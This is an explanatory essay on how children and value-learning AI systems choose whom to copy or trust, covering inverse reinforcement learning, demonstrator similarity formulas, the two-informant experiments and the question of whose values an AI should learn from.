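# Whom a value-learning AI should imitate: selective social learning, the weighting of demonstrators, and how it can be manipulated

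## Copying others, and why the choice of model matters

Social learning is learning from what others do or say, rather than alone by trial and error. Young children learn most of what they know this way, and engineers now build AI systems that learn goals and rules from people in similar ways. Both children and AI systems face the difficulty that people do not all behave alike, and some are better to learn from than others.

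*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new care home worker who has to work out where to walk without disturbing residents, when someone may change the television channel and how the queue for snacks forms. Nobody has written any of this down, so the newcomer learns it by watching others and noticing what draws a correction or a frown.

A care robot in the same building would have the same job. Suppose that on its first afternoon a nurse waits for a programme to end before touching the remote, a visitor changes the channel without asking, and an agency worker on a single shift pushes a trolley through the snack queue to save a minute. If the robot copies all three equally, it will learn the visitor's rudeness along with the nurse's tact. If it copies only the nurse, it may still learn bad habits from her, such as propping the fire door open.

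Current AI systems are not good at learning from others' behavior. Li and colleagues put large language models, the systems behind chatbots, into simulated communities with hidden, arbitrary rules. The models sometimes corrected themselves after being penalized, but they learned little from watching others keep or break the rules.

### Imitation, values and norms

Imitation in the narrow sense means reproducing someone's action. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts it with emulation, which means pursuing the same goal by whatever action works. If a nurse with her hands full opens the linen cupboard with an elbow, a robot that imitates her uses its elbow too, while one that emulates her might use its hand. Heyes (2017) points out in *When does social learning become cultural learning?* that researchers who study whom people copy usually treat "copying", "imitation" and "social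 learning" as interchangeable. This loose usage does little harm as long as the question is whom to copy.

A demonstrator is anyone whose behaviour or choices the learner observes and may copy. An informant is someone who tells the learner something instead of demonstrating it. Selective social learning means copying some people more than others, or copying more on some occasions than on others. Selective trust means being selective in the same way about believing what informants say.

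*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) briefly defines values as what people care about, and norms as shared rules or expectations that guide behaviour. Norms don't have to be written down. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) includes both the rule against theft and the rule about how close to stand to someone while talking. A person can hold a value alone, but a norm needs a community that upholds it with sanctions, which are any responses that mark behaviour as unacceptable, from a frown to exclusion. Li and colleagues accordingly define a norm as a public classification of behaviour as permissible or impermissible, backed by sanctions that others can see.

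A value-learning agent is an AI system that infers its goals, or the rules it should follow, from human behaviour or judgements, instead of being given a fixed written goal as a conventional system would be. This approach is attractive because people are bad at writing such goals down, and a system that pursues a badly written one can do things its designers never wanted. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the AI researcher Nate Soares in calling the whole challenge the value learning problem, and reports no known proposal that addresses all of it.

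### How an AI system observes people

The most direct method is to copy recorded actions. Engineers record demonstrators doing a task, such as driving or guiding a robot's arm, and train a system to produce the action the demonstrator took in each situation. Roboticists have typically assumed that there is only one possible demonstrator. According to *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023), this assumption quickly stops being true outside tightly controlled settings.

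In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer rewards a system for success. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system infers goals from behaviour. In an example from the University of Washington (2025), a tennis robot trained the first way earns a reward for each point, while one trained the second way watches professionals (its demonstrators) and infers that they are trying to score.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to train chatbots. People compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The raters are the demonstrators here, though they only judge the model's answers and don't give it any to copy.

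Before that stage, a language model has learned from a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet, and has absorbed values from it. Everyone who wrote that text is a demonstrator, most of them without knowing it.

A trained model can also pick up a pattern from examples in its context, the text it is given to work with, without further training. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) gave a model transcripts of a group's conversations and had it edit a newcomer's messages to match. The group's members were also AI models, so a demonstrator does not have to be human.

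*A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2025) treats choosing a demonstrator as a separate stage that comes before learning from one. Once the demonstrator is chosen, copying them directly takes little computation, but the learner can do no better than the demonstrator and has no example to follow in situations the demonstrator never faced. Inverse reinforcement learning can overcome both limits. The learner assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones (in the usual model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the person) and then searches for the values that would make the observed choices most probable.

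The choice of demonstrator still matters when an AI infers people's goals. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to train two agents that differed only in whose play they learned from. The players were 300 US adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. In a cooking game, they could give onions to a disadvantaged neighbour, but doing so meant delivering less soup. On average, White participants gave away 0.14 onions for each soup they delivered, and Latino participants gave away 0.24. The agent that learned from the Latino players placed a higher value on sharing. It also gave more in a separate task about donating money, though the researchers had to specify by hand that onions and money were both resources. Individuals within each group varied by more than the gap between the groups, so a small sample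 of players could by chance have reversed this result.

Anyone's behaviour is also an imperfect guide to their values. Edelman and colleagues observe that someone who puts career before relationships looks the same whether the cause is ambition or pressure from others. Impulse and addiction shape choices too, and a method that infers preferences directly from choices does not distinguish between these causes. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) adds that human values may be too complex for a learner to generalise easily from the behaviour it has seen to values it has not seen.

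### Why copying everyone fails

The case for copying is strong. Gelpi and Buchsbaum (2022), in *Children as cultural explorers*, describe groups of European explorers who became stranded in the ice of northern Canada. Many died even though they had ample time and resources to adapt. The notable exceptions learned from the local Inuit how to find food, dress and build shelter.

Indiscriminate copying has no inherent advantage over learning alone, a result that Gelpi and Buchsbaum take from evolutionary theory. Copiers rely on other people's discoveries. While copiers are rare, most of the people they might copy have tested their behaviour for themselves. As copying spreads, copiers increasingly copy other copiers and fewer people check anything, until copying works no better than trial and error. The argument applies equally to AI systems that learn from one another's output.

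If care workers in one workplace skip washing their hands three times in ten, a robot that faithfully copies them will skip it about as often. Copying only the most common behaviour would fix this case, but the robot would still learn any bad habit that most of the staff share.

A skilled person can still be the wrong one for a particular learner to copy. Taylor-Davies and colleagues give the example of a vegan in a restaurant, who gains little by copying the order of a committed carnivore, however well the carnivore knows the menu.

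*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* notes that young children's reliance on others exposes them both to deception and to innocent mistakes. The two call for different defences. A second opinion will often expose a mistake, but it is less useful against a deceiver who has also arranged that opinion.

### Rules for when and whom to copy

Researchers in cultural evolution study how skills and beliefs spread and change as people learn them from one another. They call the rules that guide copying "social learning strategies". *Social Learning Strategies*, a review by Kendal, Boogert and colleagues (2018), describes rules about when to copy, such as when one is uncertain or when finding out alone would be difficult or risky. Other rules concern whom to copy, such as successful people, older people, people of high prestige (those whom others attend to and defer to) or the majority. Others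 concern what to copy, such as a method that visibly works better than one's own.

Kendal and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults judged whether two pictures showed the same shape from different angles. They chose to look at other people's answers more often on the harder trials. Studies have found that bees, fish and monkeys also rely more on others as a task gets harder.

These strategies are shortcuts, and they can fail. Someone who copies a high-status person may adopt that person's haircut and diet even if neither contributed to the status. Harmful behaviour can spread through a population this way. Learners also switch between strategies and use several at once, so researchers cannot tell from a population-wide pattern which strategy any one person is using.

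The word "strategy" suggests deliberation, but the evidence can be explained without it. In an experiment Heyes describes, Japanese quail watched another quail press a lever by pecking it or stepping on it. The observers copied the method more when they had seen it produce food. If quail can be this selective, selectivity alone does not show that a child is reasoning about who is reliable.

Simple learning from reward may explain much of how people choose whom to copy. *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,941 participants, in which people adjusted how they learned from others according to the rewards they had received. In simulations, the same process produced several well-known social learning strategies. This is encouraging for engineers, because a machine might learn whom to copy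 without a list of rules. But anyone who controls the rewards can teach the machine to copy the wrong people.

### The two-informant experiment

Psychologists usually measure selective trust by letting a child choose between two people who disagree. *Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004) reports an early version with three- and four-year-olds, and *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007) describes the procedure in detail.

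The child watches short films of two women in differently coloured shirts. A man puts a familiar object on the table between them and asks each woman what it is called. When the object is a brush, one woman calls it a brush and the other calls it a plate. After four such objects, the experimenter asks the child which woman was not very good at answering.

The next four objects are ones the child cannot name, such as a sprinkler head. Before each film, the experimenter asks which woman the child would like to ask about the object (the "ask" question). In the film, the two women give it different names, for example a toma and a danu, and the child has to decide which it is (the "endorse" question). Both names are invented, so the child can judge only by how accurate each woman was earlier, and a child who guessed would side with each woman half the time. Preschoolers tend to side with the woman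 who named the familiar objects correctly.

The design is easy to vary. Pasquini and colleagues changed how often each woman was right to find out whether children react to any single error or keep a rough tally. In one film, one woman was right 100% of the time and the other 25%, and in another film the rates were 75% and 0%. *Development of strategic social information seeking* describes other studies in which the informants differ in accent or gender instead of accuracy.

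The forced-choice method has weaknesses too. *(In)Sensitivity to Accuracy?*, a study of trust in teachers and the internet, cites work in which the same participants chose inconsistently across similar tasks, and in which the order of presentation or a wish to be silly affected the answers. A group average above chance can therefore hide many individuals who choose inconsistently. The method also shows only which informant a child prefers, since a child who trusts neither informant much still has to pick one.

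For AI, the larger worry is the first half of the procedure. *The Quantity-Competence Presumption* (Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro, 2026) points out that a learner can use past accuracy only if it has a record of the informant and independent knowledge of the truth. The children can check an informant because they already know what a brush is, but a robot that has just arrived in a care home doesn't know any of the rules there that it could use to check anybody.

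### Four properties of a good model

Whether a demonstrator is worth copying depends on their competence, their honesty, how well their goals fit the learner's task, and their standing in the community whose norms the learner is trying to learn. A demonstrator can have any of these without the others.

Competence is the ability to get the result that one is after. Taylor-Davies and colleagues combine it with fit of goals in one expression:

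*expected payoff from copying someone ∝ similarity of that person's goals to the learner's × the payoff that person can expect by their own standards*

Only goals relevant to the task count towards the similarity. Because skill and similarity are multiplied, no amount of skill makes up for goals that have nothing in common with the learner's. A person choosing lunch can apply the formula at once because they know what they like. A value-learning agent can't yet do so, because it is still trying to learn the goals it should compare with the demonstrator's. Somebody first has to tell it what the task is and whose interests it serves.

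The formula also assumes that demonstrators are going about their own business. Someone who knows that a robot is watching may put on a performance, and then the behaviour no longer shows what that person wants. Honesty here means that what people show or say matches what they actually want or believe. It differs from competence, since an honest informant can be mistaken and a good liar usually knows the truth. But the two are easy to confuse, because a lack of either can produce a record of errors. The woman who calls a brush a plate might be ignorant or might be joking.

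A demonstrator's standing in a community matters only when the learner is trying to learn norms. A poisonous mushroom is poisonous whoever picks it, so a forager needs a competent guide, who can come from anywhere. The rule about the television channel exists only because the people in that home uphold it. Their behaviour is evidence of the rule, and their disapproval helps make it a rule, whereas a visitor's frown may reflect the customs of some other place. A physiotherapist who comes in on Thursdays may be the best person to copy when lifting a resident but a poor guide to who sits where, while a resident who can barely walk may know every rule of the common room. RLHF raters are even further removed. Wynn and colleagues object that such training aligns a model with individuals, or with an aggregate of them, and a rater who has never been to the home has no standing in it.

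## First decide what is to be learned, and who qualifies to show it

A robot in a care home has to learn facts, skills, norms and values from the people around it. It has to learn which resident is allergic to nuts, how to help someone out of a chair without hurting them, and who sits where. It needs values to decide what to do when a resident with poor balance wants to walk to the garden alone, because it has to weigh her independence against her safety.

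The best person to copy may be different in each case, and the robot would need different evidence to discover that it had copied the wrong person.

### What could prove a demonstrator wrong

Facts and skills can be checked without relying on anyone's opinion. If a nurse says that a resident can eat the cake and he comes out in hives, the nurse was wrong, whatever her colleagues think. A lifting technique can be judged by whether it gets people out of their chairs safely. Checking can be dangerous or slow (a bad technique may take years to injure someone's back), but it lets a learner compare demonstrators by their results.

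Norms can't be checked this way. Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right if everyone nearby does the same. *Young Children Selectively Imitate Models Conforming to Social Norms* mentions this example, along with eating tools and gestures, and argues that an informant can be reliable in one community and unreliable in another.

*The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026) collects ethnographers' examples of the different ways communities enforce their norms. Nayaka parents in India send young children to other households with plates of food. Among the Aka of Central Africa, caregivers may withhold food from a child who refuses to share, or insult or hit the child. An outsider may think this too harsh, but that doesn't make the Aka mistaken about what their rule is, because whether the rule is good is a separate question about values.

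Young children seem to treat the two kinds of knowledge differently. ELTE Babalabor's *Selective learning beyond social categorisation* summarises an experiment in which children aged four and five met one teacher from their own group and one from another. In some scenes a teacher's drink was too hot, and the teacher picked an object that would cool it. In others the drink was tasteless, and the teacher picked the object he usually used at home for that. When the children faced the same choice, they copied the cooling method more than the home habit, even when the outsider had shown it, and they copied the home habit least when it came from the outsider. A hot drink, like the poisonous mushroom, is the same for everyone. The home habit is a weaker test of norm learning, because a child could take it for one person's quirk.

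When an AI learns values, there may be no correct answers to check demonstrators against. What a particular resident cares about is a fact about her, and she is usually the best informant on it. But there may be no such fact about how much her independence should count when she, her daughter and the nurse disagree. To call the nurse "accurate" on that question, someone must already have used their own values to decide the right answer. A good track record in values is then a record of agreeing with whoever made that decision. Some philosophers believe that moral questions have true answers, but they have no agreed test for finding them.

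Real behaviour mixes all four. When a nurse knocks before entering a bedroom, she may be showing that the door sticks, how to knock without startling someone, what the home's rule is, or that she respects privacy. A robot that interprets the knock as a sign that the door sticks will not knock at a door that opens easily.

### Matching the person to the task

From an early age, children choose whom to ask based on the task. *The Development of Selective Trust* (Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018) reviews experiments in which children from about age three met two people with different strengths. In one of them, *Who can help me fix this toy?* (Kushnir, Vredenburgh and Schneider, 2013), one person was good at naming toys and the other at fixing them. Preschoolers asked the first for names and the second for repairs.

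Children also make assumptions about who knows what. From age three, they direct questions about food to adults and questions about toys to other children. According to *Japanese and Canadian Children's Beliefs about Child and Adult Knowledge*, preschoolers refer to adults more often than to peers as sources of conventions and norms. By four, they expect an adult, but not a child, to know what "ambiguous" means. Some children make similar assumptions about machines. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants* (2026), children choosing between a voice assistant and another child preferred to ask the assistant science questions and to believe its answers.

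Relevant expertise need not be in exactly the thing being learned. Sobel and Corriveau (2010), in *Children Monitor Individuals' Expertise for Word Learning*, found that 24 four-year-olds used what people knew about how objects worked to decide whose names for those objects to accept. In a second experiment, 40 four-year-olds accepted names from people who had correctly predicted an object's hidden internal properties, but not from people who had predicted hidden external ones. Perhaps children think that what is inside an object has more to do with what kind of thing it is. A group of 40 three-year-olds chose at chance and were less likely to notice the expertise.

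This ability is easily disrupted, though. Hermes and colleagues describe work in which the same children did two similar tasks. When one model was strong and the other knowledgeable, the children chose the strong one for lifting and the knowledgeable one for naming objects. But when one was strong and the other weak, they preferred the strong one for naming objects as well.

Hermes and colleagues explain this with two mental processes. A fast process defaults to trusting the better person, regardless of what that person is better at. A slower process works out which ability the task needs, and operates mainly when the default gives no answer, such as when both people are good at something. The slower process also requires some knowledge of the abilities involved. Only the children who could say which model was smart and which was strong matched them to the right tasks.

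An AI system that gives each demonstrator a single quality score is built to follow the "trust the better one" rule. If the physiotherapist scores highest overall, the robot will copy her seating habits along with her lifting. Scoring demonstrators separately for each task would avoid this, but someone would have to decide what counts as a separate task.

### An expert or a majority

If norms belong to a community, a learner should pay more attention to what most people do when learning a norm, and look for an expert when learning a skill. *Do Children Copy an Expert or a Majority?* (Burdett, Lucas and colleagues, 2016) tested whether children do this, using four- to seven-year-olds recruited at Edinburgh Zoo.

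The first experiment, with 44 children, tested whether competence affected whom they copied. The children watched videos of one woman getting prizes out of three wooden puzzles and another woman failing. Each woman then operated two new puzzle boxes in her own way. For half the children, the task was instrumental: to get a prize out. For the other half, the experimenters made the task normative. They first showed on a training box that one method drew smiles and applause and another drew frowns and boos. They then removed the prize and said that the boxes were for "fepping" or "blicking". In the instrumental group, 12 of 22 children copied the competent woman on both boxes and one copied the incompetent woman on both. In the normative group, the figures were 12 and three. The rest copied each woman once.

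In the second experiment, 80 other children had to choose between the competent woman's method and a different method that three other women used. The children knew nothing about how skilled these three were. The researchers showed the competent woman's demonstration three times and that of each woman in the majority once, so that the children saw both methods equally often.

| What the 40 children in each group did | Instrumental task | Normative task |
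|---|---|---|
| Copied the expert on both boxes | 16 | 19 |
| Copied the majority on both boxes | 14 | 12 |
| Copied each once | 10 | 9 |

Burdett and colleagues had expected the majority to do better in the normative task, but it didn't. The children weren't choosing at random, which would have put about 20 of each 40 in the bottom row. Most apparently had a preference and stuck to it, though their explanations gave no clear reason for it.

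The experiment leaves open whether children ignore the difference between skills and norms. Both groups used the same boxes and had just watched the expert solve puzzles, so some children in the normative group may still have thought they were facing a puzzle. With two test boxes and 40 children in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference. If the children did take "fepping" for a convention, nearly half of them consistently learned it from someone known only for being good at opening things, which would be another case of trusting the more skilled person without considering whether the skill was relevant.

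The researchers considered demonstrating competence in norms directly, by showing one woman who followed local customs and another who broke them. They decided against it because a child might see the second woman as merely strange. It is clear when someone has failed to open a box, but a person who eats soup with a fork might be incompetent, foreign or breaking the custom on purpose.

Children sometimes prefer to learn from people who depart from convention. In *Using Behavioral Consensus to Learn about Social Conventions in Early Childhood*, preschoolers distinguished an action that several group members performed from one that a single member performed just as often, but they preferred to learn from people who did something new. One explanation is that someone who only does what everyone else does has little to teach a child who already knows the custom.

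### Copying people who want the same things

Many choices, like the vegan's in the restaurant, depend on taste or purpose. In simulations from *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation* (2023), a learner earned more the closer its demonstrator's goals were to its own.

*Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* tested whether people choose this way. In the experiment, 150 adults in Britain moved an avatar around a grid, scoring points for collecting a coloured gem and losing a point for every step. They watched two simulated agents do the same. One valued the gems exactly as the participant did, and the other had different preferences.

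After watching both agents choose among familiar gems, 72 of the participants played levels in which they could see which way each agent went but not where the gems were. In both levels, 63 of the 72 (87.5%) followed the agent that shared their preferences. The next two levels showed the gems but used new colours, so nobody knew what they were worth. In the first of these, 50 participants (69.4%) stayed with the same agent, and in the second, 55 (76.4%) did. The researchers compare this to ordering what a friend with similar tastes orders in a foreign country.

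The other 78 participants had a harder problem. They watched two new agents and the two old ones choose among new gems, but collected none themselves. They then had to choose between the new agents. A participant who shared Agent 1's preferences, and saw Agent 3 make the same choices as Agent 1, could infer that Agent 3 was probably worth following too. Participants' choices fitted this pattern 65.8% of the time in the first test and 53.2% in the second, which was no better than chance. (These percentages come from a statistical model of the choices. The raw counts were 52 and 41 out of 78.) The researchers suspect curiosity explains the second result, since some people may have wanted to use the last level to try the gem they had passed over before.

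The evidence is good for the simple case but thin for the chain of inference. Only 16 of the 78 described anything like it when asked to explain their choices, and 53 people across the whole experiment mentioned choosing at random. Participants might also have thought that one agent was simply better at the game. The researchers had told them that both agents were equally capable, but accept that this doesn't rule out the explanation.

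Taylor-Davies and colleagues later turned the idea into a formal model. One measure of similarity that they use is

*similarity = sum over features of |u − 0.5| × (1 − |u − v|)*

where *u* is how much the learner likes a feature and *v* is how much the demonstrator likes it. Both run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means indifference. The second bracket measures how close the two people are. The first term makes a feature count for more when the learner feels strongly about it.

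Suppose a learner loves yellow (1) and doesn't care about circles (0.5). Ann likes yellow (0.9) and hates circles (0), while Ben is lukewarm about yellow (0.6) and indifferent to circles (0.5). Because circles don't matter to this learner, Ann scores 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben only 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Simply adding up the differences between their ratings and the learner's would make Ben the closer match.

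The learner infers other people's preferences from their choices, as in inverse reinforcement learning. It then picks someone to copy with a probability proportional to exp(similarity/β), where a larger β makes the choice more random. If β is 0.2, as in the researchers' first experiment, the learner will copy Ann about two times in three.

A learner can't study every stranger in this way, so the model also lets it generalise by group. The model assumes that people belong to hidden groups whose members tend to have similar preferences, and that visible signs such as dress or accent are imperfect clues to membership. The learner finds out from experience how informative a sign is, then uses it to guess what a stranger wants.

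To test this, Taylor-Davies and colleagues recruited another 150 adults. They first repeated the simple task with known agents, and 69% of choices (414 of 600) followed the agent with matching preferences, a clear effect but weaker than the 87.5% in the earlier experiment. Participants then watched reddish and bluish agents choose items, and chose which of two newcomers, one from each colour group, to follow. When colour was related to something the participant cared about, 79% of choices favoured the newcomer from the matching group. When it wasn't, participants showed no preference between the newcomers.

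In one condition, the researchers gave participants an avatar in the colour of the group that did not share their preferences. Participants still followed the group that did share their preferences in 69% of choices.

A third experiment gave each of 60 adults the red group's taste in colours and the blue group's taste in shapes. Participants mostly followed red agents when the hidden items differed in colour and blue agents when they differed in shape. A care robot could likewise follow the residents on evening noise and the cooks on kitchen layout, without deciding which group is better in general.

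### A learner with no values of its own

In all these experiments people knew what they wanted, or at least had known it in an earlier round. This was also true in a game from *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026), where players chose between watching another agent and exploring for themselves. The paper's model estimates the other agent's goal and how informative its next moves will be, then compares the benefit of watching with the benefit of exploring. It closely predicted people's choices. But players can judge whether someone else's search will help them only if they already know what is worth finding.

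Without that knowledge, the similarity formula cannot separate good demonstrators from bad ones. A learner with no preferences has *u* = 0.5 for every feature, so the first term is always zero. Every demonstrator therefore scores zero, and the learner picks among them at random instead of copying selectively.

Engineers could avoid this by giving the system a few starting values. The experiment with new gems suggests that a learner can generalize from a little knowledge, since participants extended a preference over familiar gems to ones they had never seen. But the starting values would then determine who counts as similar. A robot whose starting values mostly favor safety will learn from the most cautious members of staff, and copying them will make it more cautious still. It may never give much attention to the resident who could have explained why people sometimes prefer the risk.

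A preference for similar demonstrators can also become favouritism. *Copy the In-group* reports an online game in which 540 adults belonged to arbitrary groups. They preferred to copy their own group even when they saw others as more reliable or competent. This bias was stronger when social information was scarce, and the two groups' behaviour diverged even though their members were mixed together.

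This seems to conflict with the experiment in which people followed the other colour. The results probably differ because of what the participants had seen. Taylor-Davies and colleagues let people watch what each group chose, and made one group's choices more rewarding for them. In the other game, rewards didn't differ between the groups, so participants lost little by favouring their own side and got no feedback from the rewards that would correct the bias. People can apparently learn when group membership matters, but they default to their own group when the evidence is poor.

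Falling back on learning from similar people is sometimes reasonable. *The evolution of similarity biased social learning* (2025) argues that, in a diverse environment, this can steer people towards information relevant to them. A Cultural Evolution Society conference abstract (2024) on the same idea also lists the drawbacks, including polarisation, conflict and the loss of outsiders' knowledge.

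Group loyalty can also affect how people judge evidence. *Group membership biases children's evaluation of evidence* (Confer, Champ and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies with 262 children aged four to six. Children who had joined a group were more convinced by evidence for the group's belief and less convinced by evidence against it. A value learner with this habit would be hard to correct, because it would discount the people best placed to point out its mistake. Group labels can sway language models too, as discussed below in relation to majorities.

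### Learning altruism from a particular community

Choosing the community in advance is one way to avoid the problem of comparison. Oliveira and colleagues did this in the onion-soup experiment, where one agent learned from White players in the United States and the other from Latino players. They argue that an AI should learn values from the people it works among, much as a child does, because a single moral code for all AI would suit some cultures badly.

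Inverse reinforcement learning inferred numerical values from each group's play. If having a resource oneself is worth 1, the agent that learned from White players valued the other player's having it at 0.08, and the agent that learned from Latino players valued it at 0.27. A designer can inspect these numbers, which is an advantage over a system whose values are spread across billions of parameters.

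It is less certain that the difference between the two groups reflects culture. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants, and the researchers say gender and political leaning may also have influenced sharing. Everyone received a flat fee, so generous players gave up points in the game but no money. The researchers also haven't tested whether people from the two groups would differ in the donation task, as the agents did.

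The agents would also have learned different values from the same people if they had watched the third round instead of the first. Each participant played three one-minute rounds, and the agents learned only from the first, the only one in which the groups differed significantly. In the second round, some participants had a computer-controlled partner that gave them onions. These participants shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while those with a selfish partner hardly changed.

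So whoever names a community must also decide which of its members to observe and in what circumstances. A robot that watches care workers only on understaffed nights, for example, will learn what they do under pressure.

### Whose values count

When people disagree about values, a designer still has to decide whom the system should learn from. The usual candidates are the user, the affected community, a representative sample of the public and people judged to be wise.

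The simplest choice is to learn from the user. In 2018 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, proposed calling an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. This defines a technical goal and leaves open whose wishes ought to count in the end, but a system that meets it takes its operator as its guide. One argument for this choice is that people know a good deal about their own lives, and a system that overrules them is presumptuous at best. The main objection is that other people have to live with the results. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that a machine that serves only its owner would be willing to harm others for the owner's benefit. It can also be unclear who the user is. In a care home, it could be the resident, the daughter who pays the fees or the manager who bought the robot.

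Oliveira and colleagues favour learning from the affected community, and Wynn and colleagues' work on fitting in with a group supports the same choice. This answer is strongest for norms but has a serious weakness for values, which Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge. A system that absorbs a community's generosity will also absorb its prejudices, just as children pick up racial bias from watching adults. They suggest adding filters to block discriminatory or illegal behaviour. This is sensible, but standards taken from the community would let its prejudices through. The designer therefore has to say who else will set the standards, which in practice gives that person or group a veto.

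A representative sample spreads the choice over more people. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The appeal is democratic, since no single user or neighbourhood can impose its views. However, a sample that mirrors a country will include very few care-home residents, and the majority can outvote them on matters that affect hardly anyone else. Somebody also has to choose which population to sample, and a chatbot trained on principles chosen by Americans may have users almost everywhere.

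The oldest of these answers is to learn from the wise. Aristotle defined virtue partly by what a person of practical wisdom would choose. The idea is plausible because most people can think of someone whose judgement they trust above their own. But a learner already needs some values to tell a wise person from a confident one, which was also a problem for the similarity formula.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to avoid this circularity in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They asked ordinary participants to judge whether a person who moved from one value to another had become wiser, then combined the answers into a map of which values people considered wiser than others. A designer can use this method to measure wisdom without claiming to be wise. But the participants' own values shape what they recognise as wisdom, so the result still depends on whom the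 researchers ask.

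## Track records: how children judge who is reliable

After someone has decided whom an AI system may learn from, the system still has to find out which of those people are reliable. One clue is how often each person has been right before. Children use this clue too, and psychologists have studied how they do so for more than twenty years.

*Trust in Testimony* helped change psychologists' minds about Jean Piaget's view that children stay credulous until relatively late in development. Three- and four-year-olds who could consistently identify the reliable or unreliable informant across two tasks later accepted new names from the reliable one. Those who couldn't do so chose between the informants indiscriminately.

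In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, Koenig and Harris (2005) tested 119 preschoolers. Four-year-olds preferred an accurate informant to an inaccurate one, but three-year-olds did not. The younger children did better when the second informant admitted that she didn't know the names. Koenig and Harris suggested that three-year-olds understand ignorance but don't yet understand that someone can believe something false.

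### One error or a running tally

Pasquini and colleagues tested this explanation with a box of crayons that turned out to contain birthday candles. They asked each child what a friend who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. Most three-year-olds said candles, as if the friend already knew. But once the researchers allowed for age, children's performance on this task did not predict how well they chose informants. Even the 18 children who got every question about the box wrong favoured the accurate woman more often than chance.

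The three-year-olds probably did better than those in Koenig and Harris's study because the task was easier to follow. The experimenter referred to each woman by the colour of her shirt, the women never swapped places, and the children saw each woman name four familiar objects instead of three.

Varying how often each woman was right also let the researchers distinguish between three strategies. A child might trust anyone who has been right at least once, distrust anyone who has been wrong at least once, or keep a rough count. The first experiment had 20 children of each age after one exclusion. For the second, the researchers recruited 57 other children and excluded five for agreeing with mistakes such as calling a spoon a duck.

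A simple formula shows what a learner who counted would conclude. Suppose the learner begins with no idea how accurate a person is, and treats every accuracy *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). The person then gives *s* right answers out of *n*. Someone with accuracy *p* would produce that record with a probability proportional to *p*^*s* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *s*). Weighting each possible accuracy by this probability and taking the average gives

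*expected accuracy = (s + 1) / (n + 2)*

The learner estimates the person's reliability as if the person had given one right and one wrong answer before the record began. Four right answers out of four therefore give 5/6, or 83%, rather than 100%, because an imperfect informant could also get four easy questions right. Three out of four give 4/6, or 67%.

| How often the two women were right | Expected accuracy | Three-year-olds who chose the better woman's name | Four-year-olds who did so |
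|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 5/6 and 1/6 | 67% of choices | 88% of choices |
| 75% and 0% | 4/6 and 1/6 | 50% | 80% |
| 100% and 25% | 5/6 and 2/6 | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 25% (second experiment) | 4/6 and 2/6 | No better than chance | Better than chance |

The four-year-olds' choices fit the formula well. The gap in accuracy between the women is the same in the second and third rows, and these children chose the more accurate woman equally often in both. They could have chosen well in the first three rows by using two crude rules (trust someone who is always right, distrust someone who is always wrong), but neither rule helps in the last row.

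The three-year-olds seem to have treated a single mistake as disqualifying. When asked which woman was "not very good" at answering, some objected that both had been bad. This interpretation is plausible but less certain than it looks, because with only 20 children, the researchers found no significant difference between the three conditions in the first experiment. In the second experiment, however, the three-year-olds again failed to favour the more accurate woman when one was right 75% of the time and the other was never right.

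The preference also lasts. According to Corriveau, Pickard and Harris (2011), children of both ages still trusted the more accurate informant a week later.

### What the pooled studies found

Two teams have combined the results of many such experiments. Tong, Wang and Danovitch (2020), in *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust*, analysed 51 studies containing 88 experiments with children aged three to six. The children showed a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable informant, and four-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to accept what that informant said.

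*How Children Learn From Others* (Sobel and Finiasz, 2020) covered 63 papers on word learning, with 6,525 participants. When informants differed only in accuracy or expertise, children accepted the better informant's word 67% of the time on average. A child who followed the track record a third of the time and guessed otherwise would score about the same. So the effect is reliable, but one child's choice is weak evidence of which informant was right.

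How much children improved with age depended on the question they were asked. Age explained about 8% of the variation in whom children chose to ask, about 3% in whether they could say which informant was better, and less than 1% in whose answer they accepted. Sobel and Finiasz think that children can use good information before they understand who is likely to have it. They also point out that a child who asks the unreliable informant may be curious about what she will say next.

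The two reviews therefore disagree about whether children get better with age at accepting the right answer. Tong and colleagues' finding is probably the better guide for the standard experiment, because they included only studies with two informants and compared children from three upwards. Sobel and Finiasz also included toddlers and experiments with a single informant. In their data, two- and three-year-olds were above chance with one informant but closer to chance with more than one. Mixing the two designs could make the youngest children look more capable than they are and hide some of the improvement.

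Asking one question can also affect the answer to the other. Children, especially older ones, were more likely to accept the better informant's answer if the experimenter had first asked which informant they wanted to question. A child who has picked someone may find it awkward to reject that person's answer. Sobel and Finiasz recommend asking each child only one of the questions, although many studies ask both and add the scores together.

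### When accuracy conflicts with other cues

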